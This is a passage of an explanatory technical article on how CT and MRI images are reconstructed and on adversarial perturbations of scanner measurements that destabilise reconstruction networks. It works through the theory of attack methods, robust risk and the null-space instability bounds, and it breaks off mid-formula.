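# Adversarial Perturbations of CT and MRI Measurements, and Min-Max Training of Reconstruction Networks

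## How are CT and MRI images reconstructed?

Computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produce cross-sectional images of the inside of the body. A CT scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam passes through the patient along many lines, and an MRI scanner measures radio signals from hydrogen nuclei in a strong magnetic field. A computer then calculates the image from these measurements, a process called reconstruction. For decades, reconstruction relied on explicit formulas and optimisation. Many hospitals now use neural networks trained on earlier scans, which allows shorter scans and lower doses of radiation. However, a small, deliberately chosen change in the measurements can badly damage the image that some of these networks produce. One proposed remedy is min-max training, in which a second network generates such changes while the reconstruction network trains on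 them.

Most of the theory starts from one equation:

$$y = Ax + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is the image, written as a list of pixel values (a 320-by-320 image has 102,400 of them), and $y$ is the list of raw measurements. The measurement matrix $A$, also known as the forward operator, maps any image to the data a noiseless scanner would record. Images belong to image space and raw data to measurement space. Reconstruction means recovering $x$ from $y$, and its difficulty depends mostly on $A$.

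### What the scanners measure

An X-ray beam weakens as it crosses tissue, more in bone than in fat. If it leaves the source with intensity $I_S$ and reaches the detector with intensity $I_D$, then $\log(I_S/I_D)$ equals the tissue's attenuation added up along the line, as Beckmann (2023) derives in *Lecture Notes on Computerized Tomography*. The source and detector rotate around the patient and repeat the measurement from many angles, and each angle gives one view. The full set of these line sums is the Radon transform of the image, after the mathematician Johann Radon, who worked out how to invert it in 1917. Plotted by angle and position, the data form a sinogram, in which a single dense point traces out a sine curve. So each row of $A$ belongs to one ray, and its entries are the lengths of that ray's path through each pixel. (The model is slightly wrong. A real beam mixes X-rays of many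 energies and tissue absorbs the weaker ones first, but in practice people use the simple version anyway.)

X-rays carry a cancer risk, so hospitals keep the dose as low as they reasonably can. The usual controls are the X-ray tube's current and voltage; the dose is proportional to the current and roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Reconstruction Method on Clinical Chest–Abdomen–Pelvis Scans*. Lowering either means the detector counts fewer photons, which makes the sinogram noisier. Taking fewer views also lowers the dose, and it reduces the number of rows in $A$.

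In MRI, the measurement space is k-space. Each number there is one coefficient of the image's Fourier transform. It gives the strength of one wave pattern in the image, with a particular direction and spacing. An inverse Fourier transform of all the coefficients returns the image. But the scanner collects them line by line, which can take minutes, and patients breathe and move during the scan. Accelerated scans therefore skip lines. Fourfold acceleration records about a quarter of them.

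With a single receiver coil, $A$ takes the Fourier transform of the image and deletes the skipped rows. Most scanners have several coils, each most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it. $A$ then multiplies the image by each coil's sensitivity map, Fourier-transforms every weighted copy and deletes the same rows from each. Because the coils measure the same body from different places, their data partly make up for the missing rows. This technique is called parallel imaging, and *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) dates it to the 1990s.

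### Singular values, condition number and null space

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition. It consists of perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in image space, matching perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ in measurement space, and singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$, such that $Av_i = \sigma_i u_i$. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one. The null space contains every image that $A$ maps to zero, including the directions $v_i$ with $\sigma_i = 0$.

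Two pixels are enough to see why this matters. Suppose that each of two measurements is nearly the average of both pixels:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.505 & 0.495 \\ 0.495 & 0.505 \end{pmatrix}$$

The direction $(1,1)$, which brightens both pixels together, has singular value 1, and the direction $(1,-1)$, which brightens one and darkens the other, has singular value 0.01, so the condition number is 100. An image $(1,1)$ gives measurements $(1,1)$. If an error changes those to $(1.01, 0.99)$, exact inversion returns $(2,0)$, so a 1% error in the data has doubled one pixel and set the other to zero. An error of the same size in the direction $(1,1)$, which gives measurements $(1.01, 1.01)$, would have changed the image by only 1%.

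If all four entries are instead 0.5, the second singular value drops to zero, and the images $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ all give the same data. The condition number defined above excludes zero singular values, so it is now 1, the best possible. Noise is not amplified, but the measurements contain no information about the difference between the two pixels, so any reconstruction method has to get it from somewhere else.

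Single-coil MRI is like this last matrix. The rows of a suitably scaled Fourier matrix are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length one), and they remain so when some are removed, so every non-zero singular value equals 1. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, a founding paper of compressed sensing, treats such a matrix with an extra rescaling, which does not change the condition number. The difficulty comes entirely from the large null space. A 320-by-320 image has 102,400 dimensions, and fourfold acceleration leaves about 76,800 of them unrecorded. Extra coils record part of what a single coil would miss, but often only weakly, so the null space shrinks and small singular values appear in its place.

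CT has decaying singular values as well. For a disc scanned from every angle, Brandt and Horn (2026), in *Regularisation and Parameter Choice Rules for Composite Linear Inverse Problems*, give them exactly, under a suitable weighting of the measurements:

$$\sigma_m = 2\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{m+1}}, \qquad m = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

Each value occurs $m+1$ times, and the values decay slowly. Those up to $m = 399$ cover 80,200 directions, about as many as there are pixels in the disc that fits inside a 320-by-320 image, and the largest is only 20 times the smallest. Reconstruction from complete CT data is therefore fairly stable, though noisier in the fine detail. It is much less stable in limited-angle CT, where the scanner cannot go all the way round. The singular values then fall exponentially, as *The method of the approximate inverse for limited-angle CT* (2025) shows with a simulation on a 121-by-121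 grid. With few views, there are fewer rays than pixels, so CT has a null space too.

### Classical methods

Filtered back-projection is the traditional CT algorithm. It uses the Fourier slice theorem, which states that the one-dimensional Fourier transform of a single view equals one line through the centre of the image's two-dimensional Fourier transform. CT data, like MRI data, therefore sample the image's Fourier transform. The lines are dense near the centre, which holds the coarse features, and sparse farther out, where the fine detail is. The algorithm corrects for this by multiplying each view's Fourier coefficients by their frequency $|S|$. It then transforms each view back, smears it across the image along the original rays, and adds up the results. The reconstruction is exact if the data are perfect and complete. However, the multiplication also amplifies high frequencies, where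 much of the noise is, and Beckmann shows a standard test image badly corrupted when 10% noise is added to its sinogram. Practical versions cut off the highest frequencies, which causes some blur. The simplest MRI counterpart, zero-filling, enters zeros for the missing k-space lines and applies the inverse Fourier transform, which leaves ghosts and smearing.

Total-variation (TV) minimisation brings in an assumption about what images look like, namely that brightness is mostly flat, with jumps at the edges of organs. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, use it in this form:

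$$\min_x \|\nabla x\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|Ax - y\|_2 \le \eta$$

Here $\|\nabla x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\eta$ is the assumed noise level. Among the images that fit the data to within $\eta$, the method picks the one with the smallest $\|\nabla x\|_1$. In the two-pixel example, where $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ fit equally well, it returns $(1,1)$, which is a sensible guess but wrong if the true image is $(2,0)$.

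Compressed sensing theory describes when such assumptions lead to accurate reconstructions. It requires the image to be sparse, meaning that few numbers are needed to describe it in a suitable form. A sparse image has few jumps if the method uses TV, or few non-zero coefficients if it uses a wavelet transform, another common choice in MRI. If the measurements also spread information evenly enough, the reconstruction error is at most a constant times the noise level. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* gives such a bound for randomly selected Fourier rows, provided there are enough of them. The bound holds for every perturbation of a given size, including the worst one. However, it depends on the sparsity assumption, and Genzel and colleagues list the mismatch between sparsity models and real data among the method's practical limits, along with slow computation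 and manual tuning. Researchers disagree about how much protection the bound provides on real scans.

### Reconstruction networks

A reconstruction network $f$ replaces the hand-made assumption with one fitted to examples. Its developers collect pairs of measurements $y$ and good images $x$, often by taking complete scans and deleting part of the data. They then adjust the network's parameters until $f(y)$ is close to $x$ on average over the training set. Network designs differ mainly in how much of $A$ they build in.

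Post-processing networks clean up an image that a classical formula has already reconstructed. FBPConvNet, a well-known design for CT, applies filtered back-projection and passes the streaky image to a U-Net. A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the image through several scales and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry the fine detail across. The U-Net usually estimates the artefacts, which the method then subtracts from the image. These networks are simple and fast, and Heckel and colleagues rate the U-Net as a very good trade-off between quality and the computation required. However, the basic design does not ensure that the final image agrees with the measurements. *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (Auras, Gandikota and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant that does, by confining the network's correction to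 the null space.

Fully learned networks contain no formula for $A$. AUTOMAP, an early example for MRI, passes the k-space data through fully connected layers, in which every input influences every output, and then through convolutional layers. It therefore has to learn the Fourier transform from examples. This approach helps when the exact forward operator is unknown, but the networks are large and need a great deal of paired training data. A single layer that links 128-by-128 measurements to 128-by-128 pixels has about 268 million weights.

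Unrolled networks imitate an iterative algorithm with a fixed number of steps. The variational network, introduced for MRI by Hammernik and colleagues, repeats

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta_t A^T(Ax_t - y) + \text{CNN}_t(x_t)$$

The middle term is the data-consistency step. It compares the measurements that the current image would produce with the real ones and moves the image towards agreement, with a learned step size $\eta_t$. The last term is a small convolutional network that removes noise and artefacts. E2E-VarNet, a later version for multi-coil MRI, uses U-Nets for this term, runs its updates in k-space and also estimates the coil sensitivities. Unrolled designs were among the best performers in Heckel and colleagues' 2024 review. But the data-consistency correction never has a component in the null space, so it cannot correct anything the convolutional network adds there.

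### Clinical use

These methods are now used outside the laboratory. For CT, Meier, Somasundaram and Brady (2026), in *Dose‑dependent image quality behavior of recently introduced clinical deep learning CT reconstruction*, list products from Canon, GE, United Imaging, Philips and independent firms, and date the first whole-body version to around 2019. The products respond differently to dose. When Meier and colleagues scanned a test object at 12 dose levels, the spatial resolution of Canon's newest method fell along with the dose, while that of GE's stayed about the same. Nakaura, in *Impact of deep learning reconstruction on radiation dose reduction and cancer risk*, reports a 45% lower effective dose with deep learning reconstruction than with an older iterative method, across more than 10,000 body scans.

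*The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller, 2025) describes tools that typically allow MRI scans to run two to four times faster. It counts 93 published studies of certified products, of which only 27 clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions. Vendors disclose little about their algorithms, but both post-processing and unrolled designs are on the market. *Enhanced muscle MRI using deep learning* describes an unrolled design on Siemens scanners, which its developers trained on 25,000 image slices from healthy volunteers. It is harder to say how many hospitals use these tools. In a US survey, *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026), 81% of departments used some form of AI, mostly for stroke, and fewer used it to enhance image quality.

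### Measuring image quality, and its failure

Researchers usually score a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ against a reference image $x$ with two numbers. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where $M$ is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. Cutting the typical pixel error to a tenth adds 20 decibels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the images one small window at a time:

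$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}} + c_1)(2s_{x\hat{x}} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_1)(s_x^2 + s_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a window's mean brightness, $s^2$ is its variance, and $s_{x\hat{x}}$ is the covariance between the two windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The score is the average over all windows, and identical images have a score of 1.

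Both numbers are averages, so a small error that matters medically may barely affect them. If a 320-by-320 image is perfect except for a missing 5-by-5-pixel lesion, which should be brighter than its surroundings by a fifth of the maximum brightness, its PSNR is about 50 decibels. That is an excellent score, but a doctor using the image could miss the diagnosis.

In image classification, an adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but that a network mislabels despite having labelled the original correctly. In reconstruction, an adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ to the measurements $y$ that is small compared with $y$ but for which the reconstruction $f(y + \delta)$ is far from the true image.

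## How are attacks on the measurements computed?

Finding an adversarial perturbation is an optimisation problem like training, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the computer adjusts the measurements to increase the error. This requires the network's derivatives and, in most versions, the true image, which nobody has for a real patient. Researchers therefore use the method to test and train networks on images they already have.

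### Perturbing the image

Genzel and colleagues credit Huang and colleagues with the first attack on a reconstruction network, for limited-angle CT, although it altered the network's input in a way that does not correspond to noise in the measurements. A better-known attack came from Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*. In image classification, the usual attack looks for the smallest change that flips the label. A reconstruction has no label to flip, so they looked for a small change $r$ to the image that makes a large difference to the reconstruction. They maximise

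$$Q(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|f(Ax + Ar) - p\|_2^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|r\|_2^2$$

Adding $r$ to the image changes the data by $Ar$. The reference $p$ is either the true image $x$ or the network's reconstruction from clean data, $f(Ax)$. The last term, weighted by the constant $\lambda$, penalises large perturbations. Antun and colleagues point out that they could have perturbed the data directly, but they chose the image because anyone can compare $x + r$ with $x$ and judge whether the reconstruction is acceptable.

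The search starts from a faint random image and uses gradient ascent with momentum, where each step is 0.9 times the previous step plus a multiple of the gradient of $Q$. This method produced barely visible changes that caused severe artefacts in several networks.

However, a penalty gives poor control over the size of $r$. Suppose that $f$ inverts $A$ exactly. Then $f(Ax + Ar) - x = r$, and with either reference the objective becomes $\frac{1-\lambda}{2}\|r\|_2^2$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the best perturbation is zero. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the objective grows without limit as $r$ grows, and because the algorithm has no built-in stopping rule, the size of the result depends on when the user stops the search. Real networks are more complicated, but the settings in Antun and colleagues' experiments vary widely. Their $\lambda$ ranges from 0.001 for Deep MRI, a heart-imaging network, to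 20 for a CT network, and the number of steps ranges from 12 for AUTOMAP to 6,000 for Deep MRI. Changing the reference from $f(Ax)$ to $x$ also produced quite different artefacts in AUTOMAP's reconstructions. Antun and colleagues accept that the test has no unique form and recommend running it with many settings. This approach is enough to show that a network can fail, which was their aim, but it makes it hard to say which of two networks is more fragile.

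### Perturbing the data

The alternative is to perturb the measurements themselves and fix the size in advance:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \|f(Ax + \delta) - x\|_2$$

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest norm that $\delta$ may have. Genzel and colleagues chose this version because it tests every network with perturbations of the same size. Papers state the budget in different ways, which can mislead. For example, if the square of the budget is 3% of the data's squared norm, $\epsilon$ is about 17% of the norm. Other norms are possible. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) limits the change to each k-space entry separately and steers the reconstruction towards a chosen target image.

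Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, give three arguments for perturbing the data. One is that some changes to the data do not correspond to any change in the image. An image perturbation $r$ changes the data by $Ar$, which always lies in the range of $A$, the set of all data vectors that $A$ can produce. In an idealised CT scan, the line sums in every view add up to the same total, because every view covers the whole patient. A detector fault that raises the readings in a single view makes that view's total differ from the others, which no change to the patient could do.

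Another argument is that attacks on the image miss ill-conditioning. Raj and colleagues illustrate this with a two-pixel problem and its exact inverse:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & a \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/a \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose $a = 0.01$ and the perturbation $r$ has size 0.1 in the second coordinate. Adding $r$ to the image changes the data by only 0.001. The inverse multiplies this change by 100 and returns $x + r$, so the error is 0.1. Adding $r$ to the data instead gives an error of 10, because the inverse multiplies the full 0.1 by 100. As $a$ approaches 0, the error from perturbing the data grows without limit, while the error from perturbing the image stays at 0.1.

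Their remaining argument concerns errors in $A$ itself. If the scanner behaves according to a slightly different matrix $A + \tilde{A}$, the data change by $\tilde{A}x$, which may lie outside the range of $A$. With a large enough budget, the search in a data attack includes this change, but it also includes many changes that no error in $A$ would cause, so the attack is a rather imprecise test of errors in $A$. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) searches directly for the worst small shift in the k-space positions that the scanner samples.

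### When does the choice matter?

How much weight these arguments carry depends on $A$. Suppose that $A$ has full row rank, which means that no row is a combination of the others. Every data vector is then $A$ times some image, so every perturbation $\delta$ equals $Ar$ for some $r$. The smallest such $r$ is

$$r = A^T(AA^T)^{-1}\delta$$

Every measurement perturbation now lies in the range, whether it comes from a detector fault or from an error in $A$. The two attacks differ only in how they measure the size of the same perturbation. In the two-pixel problem, the image attack can also produce an error of 10, but only with $r = (0, 10)$, which is 100 times larger than the equivalent $\delta = (0, 0.1)$.

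The length of the smallest $r$ lies between $\|\delta\|_2$ divided by the largest singular value and $\|\delta\|_2$ divided by the smallest singular value, so after rescaling, the two measures of size differ by at most a factor of the condition number. Some of Raj and colleagues' experiments use random Gaussian matrices that take 100 measurements of a 784-pixel image, and for these the factor is only about 2.

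For single-coil undersampled MRI it is 1. Antun and colleagues note in the published version of *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* (2020) that a suitably scaled $A$ satisfies $AA^* = I$, where $A^*$ is the transpose with complex conjugates. For any $\delta$, the image $r = A^*\delta$ therefore changes the data by exactly $\delta$ and has the same norm as $\delta$. The two attacks still differ slightly, because $A^*\delta$ is generally complex-valued and Antun and colleagues search for a real-valued image. The main advantage of the data attack here is its fixed budget, since neither ill-conditioning nor the range of $A$ gives a reason to prefer it.

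With several coils, there can be more measurements than pixels. One of the networks that Antun and colleagues attacked uses 15 coils and 15% of k-space, or 2.25 measurements per pixel. The range of $A$ then has less than half the dimensions of measurement space. Many networks are unaffected by perturbations perpendicular to this range. If $\delta$ is such a perturbation, then $A^*\delta = 0$, so a network that uses the data only through $A^*y$ gives the same output with or without $\delta$. The variational network's data-consistency step uses the data in this way, and so do the networks that take $A^Ty$ as input in Raj and colleagues' experiments with Gaussian matrices.

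The choice matters most in CT. Networks such as FBPConvNet start with filtered back-projection, which filters the data before applying $A^T$, and the filter can turn a perturbation that $A^T$ would have cancelled into one that it doesn't cancel. CT's singular values also vary widely, so even with complete data, a perturbation of the finest detail counts as about 20 times larger in an image attack than an equally strong perturbation of the coarsest features. The discrepancy is far worse in limited-angle CT.

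The data attack may not always measure size in the right way. Antun and colleagues had in mind not only noise but also slight movements and differences in anatomy, which are changes to the image. They also wanted to separate the network's faults from the ill-conditioning of the problem, and a test that ignores ill-conditioning has some merit for that purpose. But detector noise enters after $A$ has acted and does not become weaker in the directions where $A$ is weak, so the size of $\delta$ is the natural measure for errors of that kind.

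### Projected gradient ascent

For a deep network, no formula gives the worst $\delta$, so researchers search for it numerically. The usual method is projected gradient ascent. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, start from $\delta = 0$ and repeat the following steps $N$ times:

1. Reconstruct an image from $y + \delta$ and compute the squared error $\|f(y+\delta) - x\|_2^2$.
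2. Compute the gradient $g$ of this error with respect to $\delta$, by back-propagation. This is the same calculation that training uses, continued past the weights to the input.
3. Replace $\delta$ with $\delta + 2.5\,\frac{\epsilon}{N}\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$.
4. If $\|\delta\|_2$ now exceeds $\epsilon$, multiply $\delta$ by $\epsilon/\|\delta\|_2$, which shrinks it back to the budget. This is the projection.

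Dividing $g$ by its norm keeps only its direction, so each step has the same length whether the gradients are large or small. The $N$ steps have a total length of $2.5\epsilon$, which is enough to reach the edge of the budget and then move along it.

Suppose we apply the method to the two-pixel problem with $a = 0.01$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $N = 10$, so that each step has length 0.025, and start from $\delta = (0.01, 0.01)$, where the error is about 1. The gradient points almost entirely along the second coordinate, because the inverse multiplies that coordinate by 100. Three steps bring $\delta$ to about $(0.01, 0.085)$ and the error to 8.5. The fourth step exceeds the budget, so the projection shrinks $\delta$ to about $(0.009, 0.0996)$. The remaining steps shift more of the perturbation to the second coordinate, and the error settles at 10, the largest possible.

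Starting from zero would have failed because the exact inverse makes no error on clean data, so the error is at its minimum there and the zero gradient gives the search no direction. Reconstruction networks do make some error on clean data, so a zero start usually works for them. But the error of a deep network can have many local maxima, and a single search may end at a poor one. Genzel and colleagues therefore run several searches from random starting points and keep the perturbation that causes the largest error. They choose the steps with Adam, an optimiser normally used for training, which adapts the step length for each coordinate, while Raj and colleagues add momentum.

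Back-propagation has to pass through everything between the data and the final image, including the parts that nobody trained. In FBPConvNet, the U-Net's input is $Ry$, where $R = A^TH$ is filtered back-projection and $H$ is its frequency filter. By the chain rule, a gradient passes backwards through a matrix by multiplication with its transpose, also known as its adjoint. The filter is its own transpose, so

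$$R^T = H^TA = HA$$

The gradient at the U-Net's input is itself an image. Simulating a CT scan of that image and filtering the resulting sinogram gives the direction in which to change the measurements.

An image attack must also multiply that direction by $A^T$ to turn it into a change to the image. Antun and colleagues found it difficult to choose good step settings for CT, and solved this by replacing $A^T$ with filtered back-projection. A plausible reason is that $A^T$ alone returns a heavily blurred image, so the search would barely change the fine detail. Filtered back-projection gives fine detail more weight, so the search follows a reweighted version of the gradient of $Q$ rather than the exact gradient.

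### Robust risk

To compare networks, researchers average the worst error over many images. Krainovic and colleagues define the robust risk as

$$R_\epsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \|f(y+\delta) - x\|_2^2\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their ordinary measurement noise. The maximum is inside the average, so each image gets its own worst perturbation. With $\epsilon = 0$, the robust risk is the usual mean squared error. Raj and colleagues use nearly the same measure, but start from noiseless data. In both cases the estimate comes from $K$ test images:

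$$\hat{R}_\epsilon(f) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \|f(y_i + \delta_i) - x_i\|_2^2$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the perturbation that projected gradient ascent found for image $i$. A test requires one search per image, or a few with restarts, which is computationally feasible. Training would require a new search for every image on every pass through the training set.

The robust risk combines accuracy and stability. A network that returns a black image for every patient is perfectly stable, but its robust risk is high because its error is always large. Plotting the estimate against $\epsilon$ separates the two. The value at zero is the ordinary error, and the increase from there is the error that the attack adds.

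The search can underestimate the worst error but cannot overestimate it, because every $\delta_i$ is within the budget. The procedure doesn't show how large the underestimate is, so weak attacks make defences look better than they are. In an extreme case, the exact inverse in the two-pixel problem, a search that starts from zero never moves and finds no error, although a perturbation within the budget causes an error of 10. A defence can accidentally cause a similar underestimate if it makes the gradients less informative without removing the harmful perturbations.

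Krainovic and colleagues describe a similar case in image classification. Zantedeschi and colleagues reported that adding noise during training made classifiers noticeably more robust, but when Carlini and Wagner re-evaluated the method, they found that the gains were small compared with those from adversarial training. Evaluating a defence carefully therefore means increasing the number of steps and restarts until the error stops growing, and repeating the whole search on the defended network, because the perturbations that harm it may differ from those computed for the undefended network.

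### Attacking total-variation minimisation

The same caution applies to comparisons with classical methods. Antun and colleagues tested their classical method on perturbations computed for the networks, and it still reconstructed the images well. That does not show how well it would perform on perturbations computed for it. Genzel and colleagues set out to compute such perturbations for TV minimisation, which is harder than for a network because the image comes from an iterative solver, with no layers to back-propagate through.

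The attack on TV reconstruction computes its gradient by unrolling the solver. ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers) splits the TV problem into simple updates. Each iteration solves a linear system for the image, shrinks the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels and sets the small ones to zero, then updates a running record of how far the two results disagree. Each update has a derivative almost everywhere, much like a network layer, so a fixed number of iterations written out in sequence forms a long network with no trained weights. Automatic differentiation can compute how this network's output depends on the data, and projected gradient ascent uses the resulting gradient as before.

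ADMM may need many iterations to converge. Back-propagation has to store the intermediate results of all of them, and numerical errors build up. Genzel and colleagues compensated for using fewer iterations by starting the solver's variables from values prepared in advance. For images, they also replaced the constraint $\|Ax-y\|_2 \le \eta$ with a penalty and minimised $\lambda\|\nabla x\|_1 + \|Ax-y\|_2^2$, because attacking the constrained version would have taken too much computation. The two versions are equivalent for the right $\lambda$, which they chose for each noise level by trying many values. CT still took so much computation that they report only individual images for it, not averages.

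These compromises could cause the search to miss the worst perturbations for TV minimisation. If so, TV minimisation is less robust than the results suggest, and the networks, which appeared about as robust, compare even better with it.

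## Why can a tiny change in the data ruin the image?

A small change in the measurements can cause a large change in the image in two separate ways. The first is noise amplification, in which a method divides by small singular values of $A$ and magnifies any errors in the corresponding directions. The second occurs when two clearly different images have almost the same data. A method that reconstructs both well must respond strongly to the slight difference between their data, even if every non-zero singular value of $A$ equals 1.

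### Noise amplification by small singular values

Since $Av_i = \sigma_i u_i$, a linear solver that inverts $A$ exactly has to multiply the $u_i$ component of the data by $1/\sigma_i$. This factor is the solver's gain in that direction, and it applies equally to errors and signal. It was 100 in the two-pixel examples.

Classical solvers keep the gain down by regularisation. A standard form, Tikhonov regularisation, minimises $\frac{1}{2}\|Ax-y\|_2^2 + \lambda\|x\|_2^2$. Del Aguila Pla, Neumayer and Unser (2022), in *Stability of Image-Reconstruction Algorithms*, derive how far its output can move when the data change. For a singular value $s$, the gain is

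$$\frac{s}{s^2 + 2\lambda}$$

which approaches $1/s$ as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the gain at $s = 0.01$ drops from 100 to about 1, and no singular value has a gain above 5. However, the solver now suppresses the real signal too. The data contain $s$ times the true component, so the image receives only $s^2/(s^2+2\lambda)$ of it, which is half at $s = 0.1$ and about 1% at $s = 0.01$. More regularisation therefore means more stability but also more bias. (Min-max training also changes a linear solver's gains.)

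### Two images with nearly the same data

Noise amplification can't explain why networks fail on single-coil MRI, where all the non-zero singular values are equal. There the trouble comes from the null space. Take two images $x$ and $x'$, and suppose that a method $f$ recovers each of them from noiseless data with an error of at most $e$. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $x$ to $x'$ is no longer than a detour through the two reconstructions:

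$$\|x-x'\| \le \|x-f(Ax)\| + \|f(Ax)-f(Ax')\| + \|f(Ax')-x'\| \le 2e + \|f(Ax)-f(Ax')\|$$

The reconstructions therefore differ by at least $\|x-x'\| - 2e$, while the data differ by only $\|A(x-x')\|$. So $f$ must amplify this change in the data by at least

$$\frac{\|x-x'\| - 2e}{\|A(x-x')\|}$$

Suppose that $x'$ equals $x$ plus a detail $d$ of norm 1, such as a small lesion, and that the scanner samples 1% of the detail's energy. Energy is the square of the norm, so $\|Ad\| = 0.1$. If the error $e$ is close to zero, the method must amplify this change in the data by a factor of about 10. Adding $Ad$ to the data of a patient without the lesion then makes the lesion appear, and subtracting it from the data of a patient with the lesion makes it vanish. An error of $e = 0.1$ lowers the required amplification to 8. At $e = 0.5$, no amplification is required, because the method can return $x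 + d/2$ for both patients, which is stable but shows the lesion at half strength in both images.

Zero-filling has a gain of only 1 in single-coil MRI, but it recovers only the 1% of the lesion's energy that the scanner sampled. To restore the other 99%, a method has to reconstruct the whole lesion from that faint trace, so a false trace in the data produces a whole false lesion. Accurately reconstructing details that $A$ barely records therefore makes a method unstable.

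The derivation holds for any $f$, including TV minimisation and neural networks. A data-consistency step does not avoid the bound, because $x$ fits the data $Ax$ perfectly and $x'$ fits $Ax'$ perfectly. The bound also covers ill-conditioned problems. If the detail is a singular direction $v_i$, the required amplification is $1/\sigma_i$, the same as the gain of an exact inverse. With a null space, the bound can be large even when the condition number is 1.

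Real networks do amplify perturbations by such factors. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, the attack aimed to make a U-Net draw a short white line that was not in the knee. For single-coil data, the average PSNR was 55.6 decibels between the clean and perturbed inputs, after zero-filling, and 34.2 decibels between the network's two reconstructions. The difference of 21.4 decibels corresponds to roughly a twelvefold amplification.

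A related argument limits how well any defence can work. If $\|A(x-x')\|$ is at most $2\epsilon$, the data vector halfway between $Ax$ and $Ax'$ lies within the perturbation budget of both images. The method can return only one image for that vector, so its error must be at least $\|x-x'\|/2$ for one of the two. In the lesion example, a budget of 0.05 means a worst-case error of at least 0.5. In *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021) similarly expect adversarial training to prevent the instability in some cases, but with a loss of accuracy.

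### The troublesome kernel

*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020; final version in *SIAM Review*, 2025) develops the argument into a series of theorems. Kernel is another name for the null space. The paper's instability theorem uses a single number $\eta$ to limit both the reconstruction error and the difference between the data, which gives the slightly weaker bound $(\|x-x'\|-2\eta)/\eta$. In the lesion example this is 8 instead of 10. The theorem also shows that the instability extends to a ball of data around $Ax$. The harmful perturbations fill a ball too, so an attacker does not have to find one exact vector.

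It also covers a method that recovers $x$ well but a nearby $x'$ badly. We learn less about causes from this case, since instability already means that nearby data can give very different images.

Ordinary training easily meets the theorem's conditions, because a low training error is enough if the training set contains two distinct images with nearly the same data. Gottschling and colleagues consider such pairs likely in MRI because the null space is so large. They also compared three copies of one network, and the copy trained on noiseless data was the most accurate but the least stable. In contrast, a U-Net that Colbrook and colleagues trained on images of ellipses was quite stable but less accurate, as it almost entirely washed out a detail that its training images lacked.

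A stable network can still hallucinate. Suppose that the network $f$ never amplifies a change in the data by more than a factor $L$, that it recovers an image $x+d$ from its data to within $\tau$, and that the detail $d$ satisfies $\|Ad\| \le \tau$. If $f$ receives the data of $x$ alone, with noise of norm at most $\tau$, its input differs from the data of $x+d$ by at most $2\tau$. The output then differs by at most $2L\tau$, so $f$ returns $x+d$ to within $(1+2L)\tau$. With $L = 10$ and $\tau = 0.001$, this bound is 0.021, so a detail of norm 1 appears almost intact in the image of a patient who doesn't have it.

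Gottschling and colleagues call this detail transfer. They demonstrated it with a brain image to which they added a Mickey Mouse figure that lay in the null space and a thumb that the measurements recorded well. They trained a network to recover this image at fivefold acceleration. When they removed both details, the network still drew Mickey Mouse but correctly left out the thumb. A CT network that took data from 50 angles likewise transferred the letters "SIAM" to an image without them. The researchers designed these details and trained the networks to reproduce them, so the experiments confirm the mechanism but do not show how often it occurs in practice.

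Another of their theorems shows that if a method performs well on a finite set of images, there are infinitely many larger classes of images containing that set on which the method hallucinates with high probability. The finite set can include the test images as well as the training images, so a good test score does not rule this out. But the classes in the proof are chosen to suit the method, and real brain scans may not form such a class. The theorem also provides an algorithm that avoids the hallucinations if it has information about the class.

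Compressed sensing uses information of this kind. Its robust null space property implies that

$$\|x-x'\|_2 \le C\|A(x-x')\|_2$$

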